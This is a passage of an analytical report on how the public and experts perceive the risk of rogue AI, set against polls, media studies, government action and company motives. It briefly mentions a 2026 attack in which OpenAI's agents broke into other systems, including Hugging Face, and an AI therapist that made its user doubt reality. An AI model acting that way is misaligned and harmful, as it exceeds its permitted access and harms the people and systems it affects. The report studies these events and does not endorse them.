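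The public and specialists also disagreed sharply about nuclear power. In an early study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk specialists ranked it 20th. The students and League members estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 in an ordinary year, but they expected a disastrous year to be far worse.

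Dread predicts the public's view of risk especially well, according to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015). The public and the media are also very likely to discuss hazards that score high on both dread and how unknown the risk is, whereas people often underestimate hazards that score low on both.

A rogue AI has nearly all of these features. It is new, experts disagree about how it would behave, and the person harmed might never have chosen to use it. It is by definition out of its operators' control, and in the worst case it would kill huge numbers of people. It would probably fall close to nuclear power on Slovic's map. An ordinary chatbot would fall elsewhere because people choose to use it and soon grow used to it, which may be why the same person can like a chatbot and fear AI.

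This placement is an inference, because the studies that applied Slovic's approach to AI used only part of it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, had people rate AI's risks and benefits but did not include separate scales for dread and unfamiliarity. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used the same method to compare the public with academic AI experts, and found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit.

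All three papers cite an older finding that people tend to think a technology is safer if they find it useful. The Chapman survey fits this pattern. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. As Gazzetta.gr points out, the survey cannot show whether using AI made people less worried or worried people avoided using it.

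Slovic also argued that an accident can matter more for what it signals than for the harm it does. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but Americans took it as a warning about a technology they did not understand, and the nuclear industry suffered for decades as a result. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody either, and the polls that followed may partly reflect the same reaction. Confirming this would require a poll that asked the same questions before and after July.

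The two factors help explain why so many people say AI worries them, but not why it ranks low in lists of likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war also inspires dread, and photographs of Hiroshima and eighty years of books and films help people imagine it. The factors also do not show that the public is exaggerating the risk. Slovic could compare fear of reactors with estimates of the deaths they caused. Nobody has such figures for rogue AI, and experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to 99%.

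### Worry is not the same as priority

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without committing the money, time or votes that acting on the worry would require. Those who worry about many things cannot act on all of them.

YouGov's question about contingency plans comes a little closer to measuring priorities. In 2023, 88% of Britons wanted the government to plan for nuclear threats, 87% for pandemics, 82% for climate change and 64% for AI, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was about level with meteorites, at 62%. But respondents could ask for plans against every threat, and many did. In the 2022 survey, only 16% thought bees dying out was a likely cause of human extinction, but 72% wanted a plan for it. Support for a plan therefore isn't good evidence that someone would give up anything else to get it.

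The American polls of autumn 2026 mentioned some costs. Support for caution was lower in questions that made the cost plainer:

- Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development: 86% for, 9% against (Quinnipiac).
- Safe and responsible development matters more than staying ahead of the rest of the world: 73%, against 23% who put staying ahead first (Reuters/Ipsos).
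- Pause development because AI is already good enough: 48%, against 31% for continuing (*Politico*).
- Accept that the United States falls behind other countries in order to make AI safer: 43%, against 37% who would accept the risk to keep the lead (*Politico*).

The last result comes from a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, whose other figures for the poll match The Express Tribune's. The second and fourth questions are about the same trade-off, but Reuters and Ipsos asked only which aim mattered more, so a respondent could hope to have both. The *Politico* question ruled that out, and the lead was six points instead of 50. The questions came from different pollsters and differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the wording mattered. Still, a politician who relied on the 86% figure might lose much of that support once an opponent mentioned China.

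Most people do not want AI development to end. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also reports that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. In all these questions, the burden falls mostly on AI companies or the country as a whole. The pollsters did not ask respondents whether they would pay higher taxes for inspectors or give up an AI product they use every day.

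There is less evidence about voting. AI became a theme of the campaigns for the 3 November 2026 midterm elections, notably in the races for Ohio governor and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's approach to AI. But the debate was largely about data centres, which two-thirds of Americans did not want built. Voters may object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without thinking about rogue AI.

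Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. That was the highest share for "neither" on any issue, followed by 41% for corruption in government. A party could perhaps gain by taking a clear position on AI, but these figures do not show how many people would change their vote because of it.

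Protest is a better sign of priority because it takes effort. Huge crowds have protested out of fear of nuclear war and climate change. In its winter 2025 edition, the British magazine New Humanist found only "a few small pavement protests" about superintelligence, and suggested that people are reluctant to campaign against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer. The article predates the incidents of 2026. Opposition to data centres has since shown that people will organise against AI when it affects where they live.

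## Do warnings of rogue AI crowd out other concerns?

Some AI researchers argue that talk of extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation. Studies of news coverage and public opinion give this argument little support. The effect on legislation is harder to test, because nobody can observe which laws governments would have passed without talk of extinction.

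### The distraction argument

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes one of the fullest cases that warnings of rogue AI crowd out other concerns. It responds to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The paper argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so one frightening subject can take over a public debate. On this view, making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would take time and money from work on jobs, privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the use of AI by authoritarian governments. It could also draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

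A rule written for one danger can also make another worse. A government that feared an AI spreading across networks beyond human control might restrict the open release of models. Richards and colleagues point out that this could make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies monopolise the market. Similarly, researchers who had to fill in questionnaires about extinction might spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models amplify social biases.

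The essay also argues that work on extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but that work on known harms does not have the reverse effect and may even help prevent extinction. For example, people who learn to resist manipulation by today's chatbots should be harder for a superintelligent system to manipulate. The four researchers also expect plenty of notice before any AI could do without people, because machines would first have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that AI depends on, and people could intervene at each step.

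The overlap is real but incomplete. Ordinary security precautions would have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face, but an audit of a hiring program for racial bias would not reveal whether an AI agent is likely to break out of a test. Notice is also useful only if someone is paying attention, and OpenAI took eleven days to realise that its agents were attacking other systems.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop, and they concede that the warnings draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. If the warnings increase the total attention that AI receives, its other harms may get more attention too.

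"Stop Talking About Tomorrow's AI Doomsday When AI Poses Risks Today", a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made the argument more briefly and angrily. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to develop one, which helped technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also complained that executives and technologists were dominating the discussion and crowding out other groups.

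Critics still make this complaint. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether AI researchers were having "the wrong nightmares". An audience member objected that everyone already knew about the immediate risks she had raised, such as chatbot addiction. Tufekci replied that she kept hearing people discuss only mass unemployment and human extinction. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likens attending a conference on the threat of artificial general intelligence to sitting through another religion's service. Both were describing gatherings of specialists, which may not reflect what the public hears.

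The distraction argument makes three testable claims: that news coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other harms, that people who hear about extinction worry less about those harms, and that governments that discuss extinction neglect to legislate against those harms.

### What the news covers

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The articles come from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program labelled the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. (Linguists call these labels "semantic frames", but they are much narrower than frames in Entman's sense.)

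The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The share with at least one label related to danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles grew more than sevenfold:

- Before ChatGPT: 132 × 37.7% ≈ 50 articles a month
- After ChatGPT: 842 × 44.8% ≈ 377 articles a month

The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be smaller.

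Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to concrete harms, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. Vague and concrete warnings therefore grew together, contrary to the distraction argument. However, the articles end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out, so they show almost nothing about its effect.

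*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period and fills much of this gap. The researchers collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported some harm or risk from AI, and to sort the harms into categories. An article could belong to more than one category.

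| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, use of water | 1.9% |

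Articles about societal harms outnumbered articles about existential ones by seven to one. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), but neither mentioned them often. Environmental damage is arguably the most neglected harm, though the study gives no evidence that coverage of extinction displaced it.

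These figures are approximate. The researchers compared 1,060 of GPT-4o's labels with their own and judged about 15% plainly wrong. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Errors of that size are unlikely to reverse a ratio of seven to one. A more serious limitation is that an average over nearly three years could hide a few weeks in which extinction dominated the news, such as those after the statement.

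*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 25% (Israel) to 45% (South Africa) of articles, and malicious use in 31% (United States) to 39% (Australia). The study is only partly an independent check, because the team and the period were the same. It also does not count extinction separately. One category, which appeared in 20% of American articles, covers both dangerous AI capabilities and ordinary technical failures. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets covered subjects such as ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and the end of humanity.

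Opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers focused more often on AI's short-term risks than on long-term or existential ones. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, had three academics read 74 of these articles, published up to October 2023. Eleven were mainly about long-term or existential risk, 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 did not argue about risk at all. After ChatGPT appeared, articles about short-term risk increased the most.

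None of the articles by academic computer scientists, or the 14 by politicians, concerned long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles that did. One of the study's researchers had co-written an article in the sample, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified it. The sample is small and Swedish, but it suggests that a few persistent writers can make extinction seem a bigger part of a debate than it is.

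The most recent study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), examines how people connect the different harms. The researchers used a program to group related words in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and in 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, in 2021 and 2023. The topics they found included existential risk, as well as bias, lost jobs, surveillance, misinformation and mental health.

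In interviews, Anthis and colleagues found that the moral argument about AI had narrowed to whether to slow it down or speed it up. Bias and dystopia were both reasons for caution, and innovation was the reason to go faster. If so, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction are often on the same side of the public argument, even if they dislike each other's priorities. The interviewees were LinkedIn users who had signed up for events about AI, so their opinions may not be typical even of their own profession.

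All these studies count articles, sentences or topics, but don't measure how prominent a story was or how long readers remembered it. One front-page story about the end of humanity may have more influence than ten stories about hiring software on the inside pages. Still, Tufekci's experience of specialist conferences does not match what most newspaper readers saw.

### What warnings do to the people who hear them

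Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

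The headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. The experiments are the best evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about individuals, because the researchers decided who read what. In an ordinary poll, people who were already worried might have sought out the warnings.

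Hoes and Gilardi could not test everything the critics fear. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions, whereas the public has heard warnings of extinction for years. A person might keep worrying about discrimination after a few alarming headlines but lose interest in it after hundreds. Participants could also say that every risk concerned them, as respondents in an opinion poll can, but the argument about scarce attention is about what happens when people have to choose. That argument also applies to the editors, officials and funders who allocate space and money, whom the experiments did not study.

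*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose between messages. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk, worked on the study with two other organisations. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, asking which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

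Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often among the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This result weakens the fear that talk of extinction will monopolise the public's attention. If people find such a message less compelling than one about their jobs, a campaigner who uses it is more likely to lose the audience than to capture it. In an extreme case, one of the AI professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

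Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their lives. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did move the public. The researchers reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

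The test also ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. It used only three messages per theme, and one badly received line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The researchers wanted campaigners to talk about everyday harms, and their paper argues for this. But they believe the risk of extinction is real, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create public pressure for laws that also reduce it.

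The survey also predates the AI break-ins of 2026. The researchers theorize that familiar, concrete events move people more than abstract ones, and the attack on Hugging Face was the first concrete example of rogue AI. A new test might therefore give a different ranking, though nobody died in the attack and most people have never used Hugging Face.

Experts also seem to keep other harms in mind. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. The team concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. A researcher who gave the median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts survey could still take the risk seriously without naming it first.

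### What governments did

The critics' claim about policy matters most, because laws protect people in a way that news stories do not. If that claim were right, governments that discussed extinction should have made less progress on present harms. The record since 2023 mostly does not fit this, although there are too few cases to settle the question.

**The European Union.** Concern about powerful AI models added to the EU's AI Act without replacing its rules on present harms. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 mainly to deal with those harms. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, about six months after the extinction statement and a month after the Bletchley summit. The Act bans practices such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. It sets rules for AI used in hiring, credit and policing, and it adds duties for the most powerful general-purpose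 models.

The negotiations also supply some evidence for the critics. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. This dispute over the most advanced AI put the whole Act in doubt, including its protections against ordinary AI. But the three countries objected mainly that the rules would harm European companies. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the Act's high-risk rules, it cited late technical standards and the burden on business.

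In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, covering subjects such as deepfakes and training data. A year later he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk and, two weeks after that, a law to protect children and other users of companion chatbots.

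President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on very large AI training runs and told agencies to act against discrimination by AI. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which ended both provisions. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, but that failure predates the debate about extinction from AI. A bipartisan privacy bill had already stalled in 2022.

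Britain is the critics' strongest example. Rishi Sunak held a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI and passed no general AI law. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and charities, wrote to him that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The British institute set up in that period later announced that it would not deal with bias. However, the government had published its plan to avoid new AI legislation in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The Online Safety Act, which makes it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, became law on the same day that Sunak quoted the statement in a speech.

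Warnings of extinction can even draw attention to other concerns. In a London speech during the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Reporters who had come to cover the dangers of future AI also had to report on faulty algorithms in health insurance.

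Economic rivalry has competed more strongly than rogue AI for lawmakers' attention. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies. The ban would have covered laws on both discrimination and catastrophe. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and postponed it the next year, after businesses objected to the cost. The risk of extinction was not the main reason for opposing protection against present harms in either dispute.

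By the end of 2025, people who warn of extinction did not seem to have much influence over governments either. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. One question behind the interviews was whether they felt frustrated that policymakers no longer seemed to listen.

These cases show that governments can work on both kinds of danger, but the warnings may still have taken time away from other concerns. Ministers and officials spent months preparing for Bletchley, and some of them might otherwise have worked on surveillance or benefits algorithms. A better test would track budgets and officials' time, or compare similar countries where warnings were more and less common.

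### Do companies warn out of self-interest?

Some critics also charge that AI companies warn of rogue AI because doing so helps their business. The distraction argument does not depend on this charge. Richards and colleagues believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere and haven't considered the side effects. The charge has two versions, which lead to different predictions about how a company will behave.

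**Warnings as advertising.** A company's warning that its product is dangerously powerful can also advertise the product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 could write convincing text, and that it would not release the full version for fear of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

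A warning can attract investors even when the speaker means to deter them. Anthis and colleagues describe how people who repeat the message "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" may drop the call for regulation and keep only the exciting part. They cite Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence.

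**Warnings as a way to shape the law.** Strict rules may protect large companies from competition, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small rival. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing system for the most capable models. Later that year, Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models. Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta, which gave such models away, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same purpose.

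The companies' behaviour supports part of this. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models from counting as high-risk by default. A company that asks for rules on future systems while resisting rules on its current ones is doing roughly what *Nature*'s editors described.

Other evidence fits badly with the idea that OpenAI wanted strict rules on catastrophe to keep out competitors. If it did, it should have welcomed California's 2024 bill, which applied only to very expensive models, but it opposed the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that political committees have formed to help elect American legislators who would avoid regulating AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to one of them. This looks more like an ordinary preference for weak regulation than a plan to obtain strict regulation. The evidence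 fits better with the claim that the warnings serve as advertising, since a company can gain from sounding powerful whether or not any law follows.

Financial interest is a poor explanation for some warnings of rogue AI. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote theirs decades before there was an AI industry to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. They may still have had other motives, such as fame or loyalty to a movement.

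Companies have also sometimes lost business by being cautious. Anthropic had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and says it held the chatbot back for safety testing and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then took most of the market. A delay that loses business is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but only if the company chose to delay. Anthropic's suspension of two models in 2026 is little evidence of its motives, since it was complying with export controls.

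Critics of the warnings have interests too. The *Noema* essay, which argues against regulating AI as strictly as nuclear technology, has a Google vice-president among its four authors. LeCun's employer stood to lose from restrictions on open models. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier interprets the whole dispute as a contest over control, in which each faction presents its own view as the only reasonable one. That warning is useful, but if everyone has an interest, pointing one out doesn't show who is right.

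Motive does affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and that its developer then warns about it. If the developer would give the warning 90% of the time when the system is dangerous and 30% of the time when it is safe, the chance of danger rises to 25%:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

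If the developer would issue the same warning 90% of the time whether or not the system was dangerous, because warnings are good for business, the chance that it is dangerous stays at 10%. The warning is then not evidence either way. Dismissing the danger because the developer is greedy would be as large a mistake as believing every press release.

The better response is to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's honesty. Hugging Face's records and the outside investigation provided such evidence for the attack by OpenAI's agents. Nobody has comparable evidence about the risk of extinction, so people still have to rely on arguments and the judgement of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies involved.
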